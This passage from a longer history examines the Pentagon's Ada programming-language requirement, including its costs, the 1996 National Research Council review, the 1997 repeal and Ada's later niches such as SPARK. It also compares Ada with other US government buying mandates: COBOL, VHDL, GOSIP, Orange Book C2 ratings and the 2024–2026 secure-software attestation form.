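Maintenance accounts for most of software's lifetime cost, but there was hardly any direct evidence of how Ada affected it. Mosemann estimated that development made up only 30 to 40 percent of the lifetime cost. If the share was 40 percent and Ada made development 15 percent more expensive, the lifetime cost would rise by 6 percent, and a 10 percent saving on maintenance would offset that, ignoring interest. Ada could plausibly have saved that much, since programmers at Verdix spent less time correcting Ada code and customers found far fewer bugs in it. But in the mid-1990s most large Ada systems were only a few years old, and nobody had compared one with a similar system in another language over decades of maintenance.

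The council concluded that Ada was probably better for reliability and defects, but that the evidence was too weak to call it cheaper. It saw a reasonable case that Ada saved money on custom software, particularly for weapons that have to respond in real time. That seems right for Ada compared with C and Fortran. Ada programs typically had between a third and two-thirds as many defects, and far fewer at Verdix. The evidence that Ada was better than C++ is weaker, because much of Ada's advantage disappears after adjusting for how much each line of code does.

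It is therefore fair to call Ada "safer but costlier" for a contractor starting its first Ada project in 1985. For a team with good compilers and experience from several Ada projects, there is little evidence that Ada cost more overall, and some that it cost less. The safety tax was mostly the cost of switching to Ada. Early projects paid it, while later projects and the people who maintained the software got most of the benefit.

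## 1990 to today: the market outgrows the Pentagon, the requirement ends and Ada survives

### One large customer among many

When the Defense Department commissioned Ada in the 1970s, it was a dominant buyer of software. By 1996 it was still a large buyer but no longer dominant, according to the National Research Council. The department needed as much software as ever, but its share of the market had shrunk because commercial sales had grown so fast.

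The department had hoped that commercial industry would take up Ada. This hardly happened outside a few fields with similar needs, such as airliners and medical instruments. The council collected several measures of Ada's position in the mid-1990s:

| Measure | Ada's position |
|---|---|
| US computer applications | About 2% |
| Professional programmers in the US | 90,000 of 1.92 million, or 4.7% |
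| Languages and tools named in job advertisements | Under 3%, compared with over 23% each for C and C++ |
| 53 leading US computer science programs | 6 offered a course in Ada |
| People who chose languages for non-defense companies | Two-thirds had heard of Ada, and one-fifth knew its features |

Some of these figures are rough. The job advertisements came from one edition each of two newspapers, and a consultant estimated the shares of applications and programmers. But all the figures suggest that Ada was a minor language outside defense.

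A language with few users tends to stay that way, because universities teach the languages that employers ask for and managers are more willing to try a language they met as students. The Ada Joint Program Office tried to break this cycle with teaching grants and cheaper compilers. The number of institutions that used Ada in introductory computing courses rose from 57 in 1993 to 147 in 1996, though the council doubted that the growth would last without the department's support. Defense contractors were also laying people off, and programmers who might soon need a commercial job had good reason to learn C++ or Java instead.

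Commercial products were another obstacle. Suppose a contractor wanted to use a commercial database in a command system. The database company would usually supply an interface for C programs first. An Ada interface might arrive months or years later and cost more. The contractor could write its own, but that could require detailed knowledge of the product, and somebody would have to update the interface whenever the product changed.

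In the mid-1980s, most computer makers tried to ensure that Ada compilers existed for their machines. The National Research Council found that by 1996 this job had largely fallen to individual contractors. Robert Dewar, whose company sold Ada compilers, thought hardware makers had lost interest because they no longer believed the Defense Department was serious about Ada. If he was right, weak enforcement had deprived the department of some of the influence that its remaining purchases could still have given it.

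Ada's compilers had caught up with those for similar languages by this point, and programmers could download one of them, GNAT, for free. The department had also spent roughly $29 million to $35 million on Ada 95, a major revision of the language. But many companies had evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in something else. Even Xerox, which compared four languages for large real-time systems and judged Ada the best on features, implementation and cost, kept writing most of its embedded software in C and C++.

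### Perry's turn to commercial products

On 29 June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry changed how the department was supposed to write its contracts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), set an order of preference for new systems and major upgrades:

1. The department should use a performance specification.
2. If that was impractical, it should use a standard from outside the government.
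3. It could use a military specification or standard only as a last resort, and only with a waiver.

Managers had needed a waiver to avoid the Ada standard, but Perry's order made them get one before they could impose a standard. The official who decided whether a program could move to its next phase would normally grant this waiver, so managers did not have to send the request through a separate chain of offices, as they did for an Ada waiver.

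Perry wanted better access to commercial technology. He argued that the department could no longer afford a separate defense industry and could not keep missing the advances that commercial companies were making every week, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). The department had more than 30,000 military specifications to review and expected to save almost $1 billion a year. It had been trying to rely less on these specifications for over 20 years, with only modest success, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994).

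Perry also told the services to reduce their own oversight and to replace some testing and inspection with process controls and non-government standards. This left open how a buyer would make sure software was reliable if the buyer no longer specified how to write it. But he left the Navy's nuclear propulsion director in charge of specifications for ship reactors, where a failure could be catastrophic.

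The order confused people who worked with Ada, because most contracts cited the language by its military standard number, MIL-STD-1815A. In August 1994, Noel Longuemare and Emmett Paige told the services that the order did not conflict with the Ada requirement. Ada was also an American national standard, an international standard and a federal information processing standard, so a contract could cite one of those instead.

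This addressed the wording of Perry's order but not its purpose, because Ada was still a design requirement whichever standard a contract cited. Keller, who reported on the defense electronics industry, wrote that many companies read Perry's policy as permission to abandon Ada altogether.

### The council's advice

In 1996 Paige asked the National Research Council to review the policy. Barry Boehm, a software engineering professor and former DARPA official, led the committee. Its members included Walker Royce of Rational and Tucker Taft of Intermetrics, according to a council announcement. Both companies sold Ada products, as the council disclosed in a note to its report.

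The committee recommended keeping the requirement only for what it called warfighting software: weapon control, electronic warfare, real-time surveillance, and battle management and communications. The category was narrower than "command and control," which often included logistics and other support work. Boehm said in Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* that connecting commercial products was usually the best approach for support work, and that Ada offered no advantage there.

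The committee applied the definition to parts of a system instead of the whole. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the software that guided weapons would count as warfighting software, but the software for administration or crew services would not. The National Research Council recommended requiring Ada only if a part of a system met all five of these conditions:

- It was warfighting software.
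- The department would direct its maintenance.
- It was critical to the mission or had more than 10,000 lines of code.
- No better ready-made product or specialized programming tool was available.
- No other language was justified by its cost over the software's life.

At least 95 percent of that part would then have to be in Ada. The committee admitted that the size limits were a matter of judgment and that managers might try to manipulate them.

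To reduce evasion, it proposed replacing the separate waiver with a Software Engineering Plan Review. Experts would examine a project's language together with its design, budget, schedule and ability to do the job. A project would have to pass this review before its first two major milestones. Only the largest programs would need approval from a service's senior buying official, while the program executive officer could decide for other weapons. Managers would have had less reason to hide their choice of language, although the department would still have had to find enough reviewers who understood software.

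The committee also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or drop the requirement, because it thought it was unreasonable to require a language while letting its tools decay. The department planned to keep the requirement and cut the spending. It had budgeted $10 million for Ada in fiscal year 1994 and intended to spend almost nothing by 1998, because it assumed the language was mature and companies would support it.

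Most of the $15 million would have gone to outside organizations:

| Purpose | Annual spending |
|---|---|
| Tools and technology for warfighting software | $8.0 million |
| University courses | $1.5 million |
| Interfaces to other software | $1.0 million |
| Experts to maintain the language | $0.6 million |
| Compiler tests | $0.4 million |
| A central office for information, training, monitoring and data collection | $3.5 million |

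The committee also wanted the department to use its purchasing power. Companies that sold components for warfighting systems would have to provide a working Ada interface and keep it up to date. Computer makers would have to offer an Ada compiler when they released the hardware, with a price and quality comparable to other compilers. These rules would have applied to companies that chose to sell to this part of the market, where the department was still the main customer.

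The two companies with members on the committee stood to benefit from such spending. The tools budget alone included about $5 million a year for projects that the department and industry would fund together. But it seems unlikely that the two members simply wrote their employers' wishes into the report. The committee also advised ending the requirement for most types of software, which an Ada company would not obviously want. Ralph Crafts of the Ada vendor OC Systems called the report a publicity disaster for the Ada community, according to Route Fifty.

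### Whether $15 million was worth spending

The committee justified the $15 million with a short calculation about existing code. The department had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems. The committee assumed that programmers would change 8 percent of it each year, at $40 per changed line:

50,000,000 × 0.08 × $40 = $160 million a year

It then assumed that the investment would improve the tools enough to cut this cost by 8 percent, and would cut it by another 8 percent by making programmers with Ada experience easier to find:

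$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 = about $135 million a year

The saving is about $25 million a year, or $10 million more than the investment.

The committee chose some of these numbers cautiously. It thought changing weapons software actually cost at least $75 a line. At $75, the annual cost would be $300 million and the saving about $46 million. The two 8 percent improvements are more doubtful. They came from a general cost model and the committee's judgment about how Ada's tools would develop with and without public money. At the lower price the committee used, the saving from only one improvement would be $12.8 million, which would not cover the investment. The department would break even if each improvement were about 4.8 percent. The committee also expected the better tools to take about five years to develop, so the department would spend tens of millions of dollars before receiving the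 full benefit.

This calculation supports spending money on Ada, but it doesn't show that new software should be in Ada, because the 50 million lines needed maintenance whatever language the department chose for its next missile. The committee's case for using Ada in new software relied on the evidence about defects and on an argument about military competition. American contractors had many programmers who knew both Ada and weapons, and the committee thought it would be expensive for an adversary to match them. This argument is less convincing, because the standard was public, the compiler was free, and much of the advantage came from knowledge of weapons, which programmers could also apply in C++.

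### The industry's case for repeal

In a July 1996 statement, which Garlington (1996) posted for other Ada users as *AIA Position on Ada*, the Aerospace Industries Association asked the council to recommend ending the requirement completely. The association wanted developers of weapons software to choose a language by weighing costs and benefits, as they already did for commercial hardware and other ready-made products. It did not argue that Ada was a bad language.

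The association also rejected the idea that Ada depended on the requirement. It wrote that Ada was so good for large embedded systems that "the marketplace would not let it die." An online reader replied sarcastically with the example of Betamax, which had lost to VHS despite being, in the reader's view, the better video format.

The council agreed that many contractors would choose well if free to, but it objected that the department often could not tell when they had chosen badly. The department bought most systems one at a time and compared bids largely on development cost, giving less weight to reliability and ease of change because they were harder to measure. A bidder could offer something cheap but fragile, and program offices often lacked the expertise to reject it. Across many programs, the department could end up with a mixture of good and bad software in a growing number of languages.

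This is a good argument for some central rule on critical software, but the same shortage of experts had already undermined the existing rule, so the committee's plan depended mostly on its new review. If the review worked, officials could catch poor choices in any language, and a separate Ada requirement would matter less. Without an effective review, contractors could probably evade a narrower requirement as they had the broad one.

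### Paige ends the requirement

In an email dated 27 February 1997, Paige accepted all of the committee's recommendations except keeping the warfighting requirement, which he thought should also end. He wanted Ada to remain the preferred language for weapons and command systems, and he supported the $15 million a year. He expected a required software engineering plan to produce the same results without the resentment the Ada requirement caused. Harbaugh (1997), in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, posted the email but couldn't vouch for it. A Pentagon spokeswoman gave Keller the same account of Paige's views.

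People who sold and used Ada disagreed about the plan in their replies to Harbaugh. Dewar thought a real preference might work better than a requirement that officials ignored. He had heard from a project director whose team wanted to use Ada but whose general insisted on C++ while the requirement was still in force. David Emery, a part-time soldier, expected managers to ignore a preference too, since nobody had punished them for ignoring the requirement.

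Dave Wood, who worked for the Ada vendor Aonix, suggested that the department give contractors who offered Ada a 20 percent advantage when it compared software bids. A $115 million bid in Ada would then count as $92 million and beat a $100 million bid in C. Wood reasoned that if the government believed Ada saved money later, it should be willing to reward its use now, and otherwise it should stop asking for Ada. His company would have profited from the bidding advantage, but the advantage would also have given contractors a reason to accept Ada's early costs.

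Larry Kilgallen, another participant, preferred to let contractors choose any language but make them pay for maintenance and for damage caused by errors. Ken Garlington of Lockheed Martin replied that nobody had worked out how to do this. The department certified a system as correct before accepting it, which made it hard to blame the contractor afterward, and a contractor could hardly be held responsible for maintenance that someone else carried out. Garlington predicted that after the change, initial costs would fall and the department would do less maintenance. He thought the new policy would look like a success because the cost of neglected maintenance was hard to measure.

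Paige signed the final memo, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), on 29 April 1997. In it, he told his staff to remove the requirement from Directive 3405.1 and said that managers no longer needed waivers to use other languages. The order took effect immediately, although formally revising the directive would take longer (Brown, 1997, *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*).

Managers were now supposed to choose a language as part of the system's overall engineering. *Paige memo on USDoD Ada usage* (Garlington, 1997) gives the complete list of factors, which included safety, reliability, tools, staffing, schedule and long-term maintenance. This was close to what the aerospace association had asked for. The memo was weaker than Paige's February plan. Ada was only "one of the languages considered," with no stated preference for it. Officials "may" review the choice at a milestone,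 whereas the committee had wanted projects to pass a review before proceeding.

The program office denied that the department was abandoning Ada. In answers that Ada Home (1997) published that April, it said that managers would find it very hard to justify a nonstandard, proprietary language in a software plan review. The review was probably enough to prevent a return to the hundreds of languages of the 1970s, but it gave managers no reason to prefer Ada to C or C++, which were widely used and had many suppliers.

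### The money and the program office

The department did not spend the $15 million either. Nextgov's *DOD rethinks closing AJPO* (1996) reported that officials had considered closing the program office as early as 1996 but hesitated because this would send "the wrong signal." The 1998 budget contained no money for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out that this contradicted the advice the department had commissioned, but the department still scheduled the office to close in September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998). The office had cost about $4 million a year.

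The Ada Resource Association, a group of compiler and tool companies, took over the information service and compiler testing. Lieutenant Colonel Drew Hamilton, who had run the program office in early 1997, thought the companies were poorly placed to settle difficult disputes about the tests because they would be judging their own products and those of their competitors. He also regretted the loss of training, since the office had helped teach Ada to more than 7,000 military personnel.

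Anthony Valletta, then acting assistant secretary, told Congress in February 1998 that Ada was a commercial success and no longer needed government projects to support it. He said the department now put all languages on an "equal footing." They were equal under the rules, but they had very different levels of commercial support. Managers who compared the cost of tools and programmers that year would often find C++ cheaper to start with.

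### What happened to the Ada law

Congress had put the requirement into the defense appropriations acts for fiscal years 1991, 1992 and 1993. In March 1997 Charles Sampson, who had spotted loopholes in the first version, asked how Paige could cancel something Congress had ordered.

The law had probably already expired. The Air Force Materiel Command's lawyers reached that conclusion in August 1996, reversing their earlier advice. One of them, Marilyn Corbin, explained why in a memo that Garlington (1996) posted as *Revised AFMC intepretation of Ada law*. An appropriations act normally applies for one fiscal year, but a clause can last longer if its wording shows that Congress meant it to, for example by giving a date after which it will apply. The first two Ada clauses gave a starting date of June 1991, but Congress repeated them each year, which suggested that it did not consider them permanent.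 Corbin wrote that the 1993 clause had no starting date. In the July memo that she withdrew, she had quoted the clause with the date, which may explain why she changed her mind.

By this reading, the last clause expired on 30 September 1993 and no later act had renewed it, so the legal requirement had lasted a little over two years. After that, only the department's own policy required Ada, and Paige was responsible for that policy. This reading was one command's legal advice, not a court ruling. Still, when the Senate committee complained about the department's plans for Ada in 1997, the passage Route Fifty quoted was about money and did not accuse the department of breaking the law.

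### The F-35 and C++

After the requirement ended, Lockheed Martin chose C++ for most of the software in the F-35 fighter, whose main development contract it won in 2001. It had written most of the software for its earlier stealth fighter, the F-22, in Ada. The usual explanation for the change is that C++ programmers were easier to hire and more companies sold tools for the language. Staffing and tools were both on Paige's list of factors.

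Lockheed restricted its programmers to part of C++. In 2005 it published a coding standard of more than 200 rules for the aircraft. Programmers could not use exceptions, for example, and a program could not request more memory after it finished starting up. The standard also called for a special array type for passing data between parts of a program, because an ordinary C++ array does not store its length.

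Some of these rules were meant to prevent mistakes that an Ada compiler would have caught or checked for automatically. Lockheed needed reviewers and separate checking tools to enforce them. In return, it got a large supply of programmers and tools, and the freedom to design its own restrictions. The F-35's software was years late, but there is no good evidence that C++ caused the delay. The program was extremely large and had many other problems, and Ada projects had run late too.

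### Where people still use Ada

Ada did not disappear. In 1999 an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories complained online that it was failing to grow. Dewar replied that some projects would drop Ada and others would take it up, and that his company was seeing far more of the second kind. A company that sells Ada compilers is naturally more likely to hear from people adopting the language than from those leaving it. But the language did keep its place in several fields where failures are dangerous or expensive:

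- **Aviation:** Ada runs systems on Boeing and Airbus airliners and on the Eurofighter, a European combat aircraft.
- **Rail:** Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers proved important properties of its safety software mathematically and then translated the design into Ada.
- **Space:** Ariane 5 continued to use Ada after its first flight failed, and flew until 2023.

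Fewer companies supply Ada tools now, but the tools are still available. Rational and Aonix dominated the market in 1996, and the software company PTC later acquired both of their Ada product lines. Dewar's company, AdaCore, became the leading specialist. GNAT is still free, and the international standard has been revised several times, most recently as Ada 2022. There are far fewer Ada programmers than C++ programmers, so employers often have to train their own. AdaCore now also sells tools for Rust, a newer language whose compiler prevents many memory errors.

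The council had warned that without investment Ada would become a minor language like Jovial and CMS-2, two older military languages with few tools. The aerospace association had predicted that the market would keep Ada alive. Both were partly right. Ada is a niche language, but it has a modern standard, a free compiler and customers outside defense. The government also helped Ada survive, because the program office helped to pay for the development of that compiler, GNAT, before the office closed.

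### SPARK

SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, has attracted some of the language's most interesting new users. Its tools try to prove, before a program runs, that Ada's run-time checks can never fail.

In the earlier example of an aircraft with four fuel tanks, a faulty sensor sent tank number 5, and the Ada program raised an exception. A SPARK programmer could add a condition to the procedure that stores the reading:

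```ada
procedure Store (N : Integer; Reading : Liters)
  with Pre => N in 1 .. 4;
```

The condition means that any code calling `Store` must provide a number from 1 to 4. The tools check every call and report a problem if they can't prove this. If a programmer passes the sensor's number straight to `Store`, the proof fails, because the sensor might send a number outside that range. The programmer has to test the number first and decide what to do if it is out of range. The tools can then also prove that converting it to a tank number inside `Store` will always succeed.

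Once the tools have proved that a check can't fail, the team can remove it from the finished program, which then runs faster without losing that protection. This reduces one of Ada's long-standing drawbacks, but programmers have to write the conditions and sometimes restructure their code until the proof works. The result also depends on correct assumptions. SPARK could have made the Ariane engineers write down how large the rocket's horizontal speed might get, but it could not have revealed that Ariane 5 would fly a different path from Ariane 4.

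Britain's air traffic control service has used SPARK since 2011 in a system that helps controllers predict conflicts between aircraft. A team at Vermont Technical College used SPARK to write the software for a small satellite launched in 2013. In 2018 the chip company NVIDIA began testing SPARK on some of its firmware, the low-level software built into its products, and then adopted it for parts where security was especially important. For those parts, a proof that covers every possible input is more useful than another round of tests, because an attacker needs only one mistake that the testers missed.

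NVIDIA did this without a Pentagon requirement. It paid for the extra work because the software was small and critical, and because a security flaw could affect a very large number of chips.

### How much the requirement contributed

The civilian users show that companies will choose Ada without a legal requirement if they expect to pay for failures themselves, as Boeing did in 1985. Airlines, rail operators and aircraft makers also have to satisfy safety regulators, who demand evidence that critical software works. These companies therefore have reason to prefer a language that makes errors easier to find. The Pentagon's program managers had less reason, because they usually left their programs before the maintenance bills arrived.

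The requirement still affected these companies. Boeing could choose Ada only because the department had already paid to design it and set up a way to test compilers. The requirement very likely also drew more companies into writing compilers, and civilian users could then buy better tools at lower prices. Some of those compiler makers would probably have entered the market without the requirement, since the department could have bought compilers directly or paid for their development.

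There is less evidence about how much the requirement changed the department's own software. In the mid-1990s, Ada made up a far larger share of the department's mission-critical code than of applications nationwide. Much of that gap would have existed without the rule, because Ada was designed for weapons and Boeing's suppliers used it heavily for similar work. The change from Ada on the F-22 to C++ on the F-35 suggests that the rule influenced some large programs. But C++ had become much more popular between the two decisions, and Lockheed might have chosen it even under the requirement if it could have obtained a waiver.

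## 1960 to 2026: other software requirements imposed by US government buyers

US officials have often tried to change computers or software by refusing to buy products that didn't meet their requirements. Five other attempts help show whether Ada's history was typical. The earliest, in 1960, concerned a programming language for business. The latest was a form that software companies had to sign from 2024 until the White House made it optional in January 2026.

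### COBOL: a compiler with every computer

In the late 1950s, changing computers often meant rewriting programs. A 1959 survey put the average cost of programming at $800,000 per computer installation, according to *Developing COBOL* by gilpress. The Defense Department had 225 computers in service and 175 on order, and had already spent more than $200 million on programs.

In May 1959 computer users, manufacturers, academics and officials met at the Pentagon to plan a common business language that would run on any computer. Six manufacturers and three government agencies worked on the design, and the Defense Department published the first specification of the language, COBOL, in April 1960. That December, engineers ran essentially the same COBOL program on computers from two manufacturers, according to History of Information's *Grace Hopper and Colleagues Introduce COBOL*.

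The Defense Department announced that it would buy or lease only computers that could run COBOL. Manufacturers had to write a compiler for each line of computers, but they could spread the cost over all their customers and keep selling their own languages. The Ada requirement instead applied to the contractors that wrote programs.

A later federal rule, preserved in files released by the CIA, also covered the choice of language for individual programs. It allowed several exceptions without a waiver. For example, agencies could use other tools to produce reports if these were clearly cheaper, and the rule did not apply to small computers that normally had no COBOL compiler. By contrast, many projects without a good Ada compiler still needed a waiver.

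The government also tested compilers. The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *COBOL Compiler Validation* reports on a Control Data compiler, and its results apply only to one version of that compiler on one computer and operating system. The service could publish its results, so other customers could use them too.

COBOL spread widely in business as well as in the Pentagon. It might have succeeded without the Pentagon's demand, because manufacturers had helped design it and many companies wanted programs they could move between computers. But IBM already had its own business language, and the demand gave the company a reason to support COBOL sooner. The Pentagon was a very large customer in 1960, although its exact share of the market is uncertain.

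### VHDL: a description with every custom chip

In March 1980 the Defense Department began a program to develop faster chips for weapons. Many were custom chips that only one company made. If that company stopped making a chip, another supplier would need to know exactly what the chip did, and paper diagrams described such complicated circuits poorly.

The department therefore paid for VHDL, a language for describing hardware. An engineer writes down what a circuit does, and a program called a simulator works out how it would respond to different inputs. Suppose a circuit should raise an alarm if either of two sensors reports a fault. In VHDL, the central line might be:

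```vhdl
alarm <= fault_a or fault_b;
```

The engineer can simulate all four combinations of the two inputs and compare the results with the real chip. Real chips have far too many combinations to test them all, but the method is the same.

In July 1983 the Defense Department hired Intermetrics, IBM and Texas Instruments to develop the language VHDL. Intermetrics had earlier lost the competition to design Ada. The department spent $17 million on VHDL and $16 million on design tools, according to *History of VHDL*.

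The developers held public reviews of each draft and released the last government version in August 1985. The department then gave all rights in VHDL to the IEEE, an engineering society, which made it a standard in December 1987. Doulos' *A Brief History of VHDL* explains that toolmakers could start work from the 1985 version, two years before the standard. Most of Ada's compilers, by contrast, came after the requirement.

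In the late 1980s a military standard began to require a VHDL description with every custom chip delivered to the department. A supplier could still design the chip by another method and write the description afterward. Writing it took extra work but did not make the chip slower or more expensive to manufacture.

A reviewer could run the description in a simulator, but judging whether it was complete took expertise. The Department of Defense's *Documentation of Digital Electronic Systems with VHDL* (1996) advised officials on how to write VHDL into contracts and review what suppliers delivered. It is unclear how often officials did so. By then the military standard had become a non-binding handbook. Individual contracts could still require VHDL, and the department issued instructions for such contracts as late as 2006.

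Commercial chip designers adopted VHDL widely after 1987, according to IEEE's *Very high speed integrated circuits*. They used it to design circuits as well as document them, because other programs could turn a VHDL description into a circuit design. A company that learned VHDL for a military contract could therefore use it for its other products. Many American companies, however, preferred Verilog, a rival language that had started as a commercial product.

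### GOSIP: networks that agencies bought but did not use

By the late 1980s many federal agencies had "islands" of computers that could not exchange data, according to a description of GOSIP, the new federal network standard, on GlobalSpec (1991). Officials wanted agencies to move to OSI, a family of international protocols, or rules for communication between computers. GOSIP specified which OSI protocols to buy, and its first version covered email and file transfer.

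The government adopted GOSIP in February 1989. It became compulsory for new networking products and major upgrades in August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. At the time, many people expected OSI to succeed. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) discussed how internet engineers would integrate OSI into the internet.

But agencies already had a working alternative, TCP/IP, the internet's own protocols, which the Pentagon had funded. The rule covered what agencies bought and did not prohibit them from using something else, so an agency could comply by buying an OSI product and leaving it unused. A paper quoted in Purvy's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) found that many network administrators therefore kept running TCP/IP, which was more familiar and easier to obtain.

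Other engineers in the same online discussion remembered similar evasion:

- Andrew Malis had written a plan for moving a military network to OSI. In a message quoted by Ricker (2022), he was sure that it "just went on a shelf."
- Bill Ricker recalled that offices with small budgets and tight schedules ordered ordinary commercial products and justified them as off-the-shelf purchases.
- Crocker (2022) had managed engineers at a company that developed both kinds of software. Europe was the center of support for OSI, yet it provided much of the company's TCP/IP revenue.

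These are memories from about 30 years later, but they fit what happened. TCP/IP became the standard for nearly all computer networks, and in 1995 the government revised its standard to let agencies buy TCP/IP.

Stricter enforcement of GOSIP could have made things worse, because a network is useful mainly for the other people on it. If the Agriculture Department had switched to OSI while universities and companies stayed with TCP/IP, it would have needed extra equipment to translate between the two. Administrators who avoided GOSIP probably saved the government money, while those who avoided Ada may have passed costs on to whoever maintained the software later.

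### C2: security ratings for operating systems

In 1983 the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. A system rated C2 had to let users control who could open their files. It also had to record security-related actions and clear old data from storage before giving the space to another user.

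Systems rated B1 or higher also had to enforce security labels. For example, a program could not copy the contents of a Top Secret file into a file marked Secret, even if the file's owner allowed it.

The center expected companies to start with C2 and move up, but few did. In 1987 a government committee told agencies to have C2 protection for national security information within five years, which officials called "C2 by '92." *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the results. Lipner had reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's program for developing secure software.

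Government teams examined each product, so checking was much stricter than for Ada. Suppliers found the evaluation hard to predict. An early draft had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. People at the time thought this was because RACF did not clear reused storage, which IBM's engineers believed would slow the computer too much. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents that suppliers had not expected to need for C2. Suppliers had to hire people to write these documents, although their developers didn't use them.

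Teams completed 30 evaluations from 1984 through 1992, then 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. These totals cover every rating and count some products more than once. Most of the increase came after the 1992 deadline, perhaps because evaluations took so long. The policy worked in the sense that most major suppliers sought C2 ratings for their standard operating systems, and an agency could hardly buy a commercial system that had not been evaluated.

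The higher ratings attracted few customers. Digital Equipment canceled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a system for a B2 rating and then gave it to another company. Businesses did not want security labels, and a Navy experiment found that a label-based email system was almost unusable. Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how companies built their products.

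C2 features such as file permissions and activity records are now common, but companies might have added them anyway. The ratings were also a poor indication of whether a system could resist an attack. In the late 1990s researchers began finding many flaws in commercial products, and the evaluated ones did no better than the rest. An operating system could have every required feature and still contain a coding error that let an attacker in. Lipner thought the Orange Book had probably done more harm than good, partly because it led researchers and suppliers to spend years on features that few people used.

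### A signature from every software supplier

In May 2021, after hackers broke into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. The order led to a requirement for software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, such as checking for vulnerabilities before each release and keeping track of where their code came from.

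*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) set out the rule for the White House budget office. Agencies had to obtain an attestation before using new software or major new versions of existing software. A supplier that could not follow every required practice could instead explain how it reduced the risk and submit a plan to fix the gaps. An agency could require an independent assessment for important software, but the supplier's own attestation was normally enough. Only the budget director could grant a waiver.

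The original deadline for all software was September 2023. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) delayed it until six months after the government approved a standard form. The update also exempted free, publicly available products such as web browsers, because agencies could not negotiate with their makers. If a supplier provided neither an attestation nor an acceptable plan, the agency had to stop using its software.

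After suppliers and others commented on the form, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) softened some of the wording. The signer would now attest "to the best of my knowledge," and one practice became a "good-faith effort." CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) estimated that 16,688 suppliers would respond and that the paperwork would cost them about $13.3 million, or roughly $800 each. That figure did not include the cost of changing how they developed software. The estimate allowed for 14,105 suppliers to write plans for fixing gaps, so CISA apparently expected about 85 percent of respondents to fall short of at least one practice.

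The government approved the form in March 2024, according to Mondaq's *Software Developments*, so the final deadline fell that September. CISA opened an online repository for completed forms. A draft of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* warned that a deliberately false statement could be a crime, but nobody routinely checked whether the statements were true.

In January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed an order acknowledging that some suppliers promised to follow security practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, suppliers would have to submit evidence with their attestations. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and compare a sample with the evidence. The White House would publish the results and could refer attestations that failed to the attorney general.

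These checks depended on new contract rules, but in June 2025 President Trump deleted that part of the order, as Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) shows. Agencies still had to collect the forms, but NRC OIG's *Audit of the NRC's Implementation of FISMA* (2025) found some missing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The auditors told the commission to get them or request an extension or waiver. In December it decided to accept the risk and stop asking suppliers, according to NRC OIG's *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Implementation* (2025).

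The budget office ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and criticized it for ignoring insecure hardware. Agencies still have to keep an inventory of their software and decide how to check that it is secure. They may use the old form or ask for a list of a product's components, but neither is required. The auditors then closed their recommendations to the nuclear commission.

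"Unproven" was fair, since there was no good evidence that attestations had made software safer, but the government had also dropped the checks that might have provided such evidence. "Burdensome" is more debatable. Lipner, by then executive director of the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome for companies with mature security programs. Companies without such programs would have had to do more, but the rule was meant to change how they worked.

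Lipner also pointed out that one attestation had been valid for the whole government. If each agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers may have to do more paperwork. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster also expected more uncertainty for suppliers. The change also weakens the government as a buyer, because a supplier might change its methods to keep all its federal customers but may not do so for one small agency.

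### How Ada compares

| Requirement | Buyer's share | Cost to the supplier | Ease of checking | Usefulness to other customers | Funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | Large, exact share uncertain | One compiler for each line of computers | Easy, with test programs | High | Manufacturers wrote compilers | Widely adopted |
| VHDL | Uncertain, probably small | One description for each chip | Moderate, with a simulator and expert review | High | Department spent $33 million | Widely adopted |
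| GOSIP | Uncertain | A second family of network products | Easy at purchase, harder in use | Low once TCP/IP was common | Suppliers developed products | Largely ignored, then dropped |
| C2 | Too small to change basic designs | Extra features, staff and documents | Slow, with expert evaluators | Moderate for C2, low for higher ratings | Government paid evaluators, suppliers prepared products | Ratings became common, but security gains were doubtful |
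| Attestations | Varied by supplier | About $800 in paperwork, plus any changes in practice | Easy to see a form, hard to verify it | Potentially high | Suppliers paid | Made optional after 16 months, with unknown effects |
| Ada | Dominant in the 1970s, much smaller by the 1990s | High at first, for compilers and training | Easy, but officials rarely checked | High in a few fields, low elsewhere | Department paid for the language and many tools | Often evaded, then dropped |

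Usefulness to other customers fits the results best. Companies had commercial reasons to support COBOL and VHDL, so they continued even when no official was checking. Few customers outside government wanted OSI once they had TCP/IP, and most commercial programmers were content with C or C++. Within the Orange Book program, the government, the evaluators and many of the suppliers were the same for C2 and the higher ratings, but only the features that ordinary customers could use became common. However, the higher ratings also cost much more to achieve, so demand may not be the whole explanation.

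Timing may also have mattered. COBOL arrived before any other business language had become an industry standard, and VHDL came while companies were still choosing how to describe chips. Agencies already had TCP/IP when GOSIP became compulsory. Ada fell between these cases, because C was spreading while contractors waited for usable Ada compilers.

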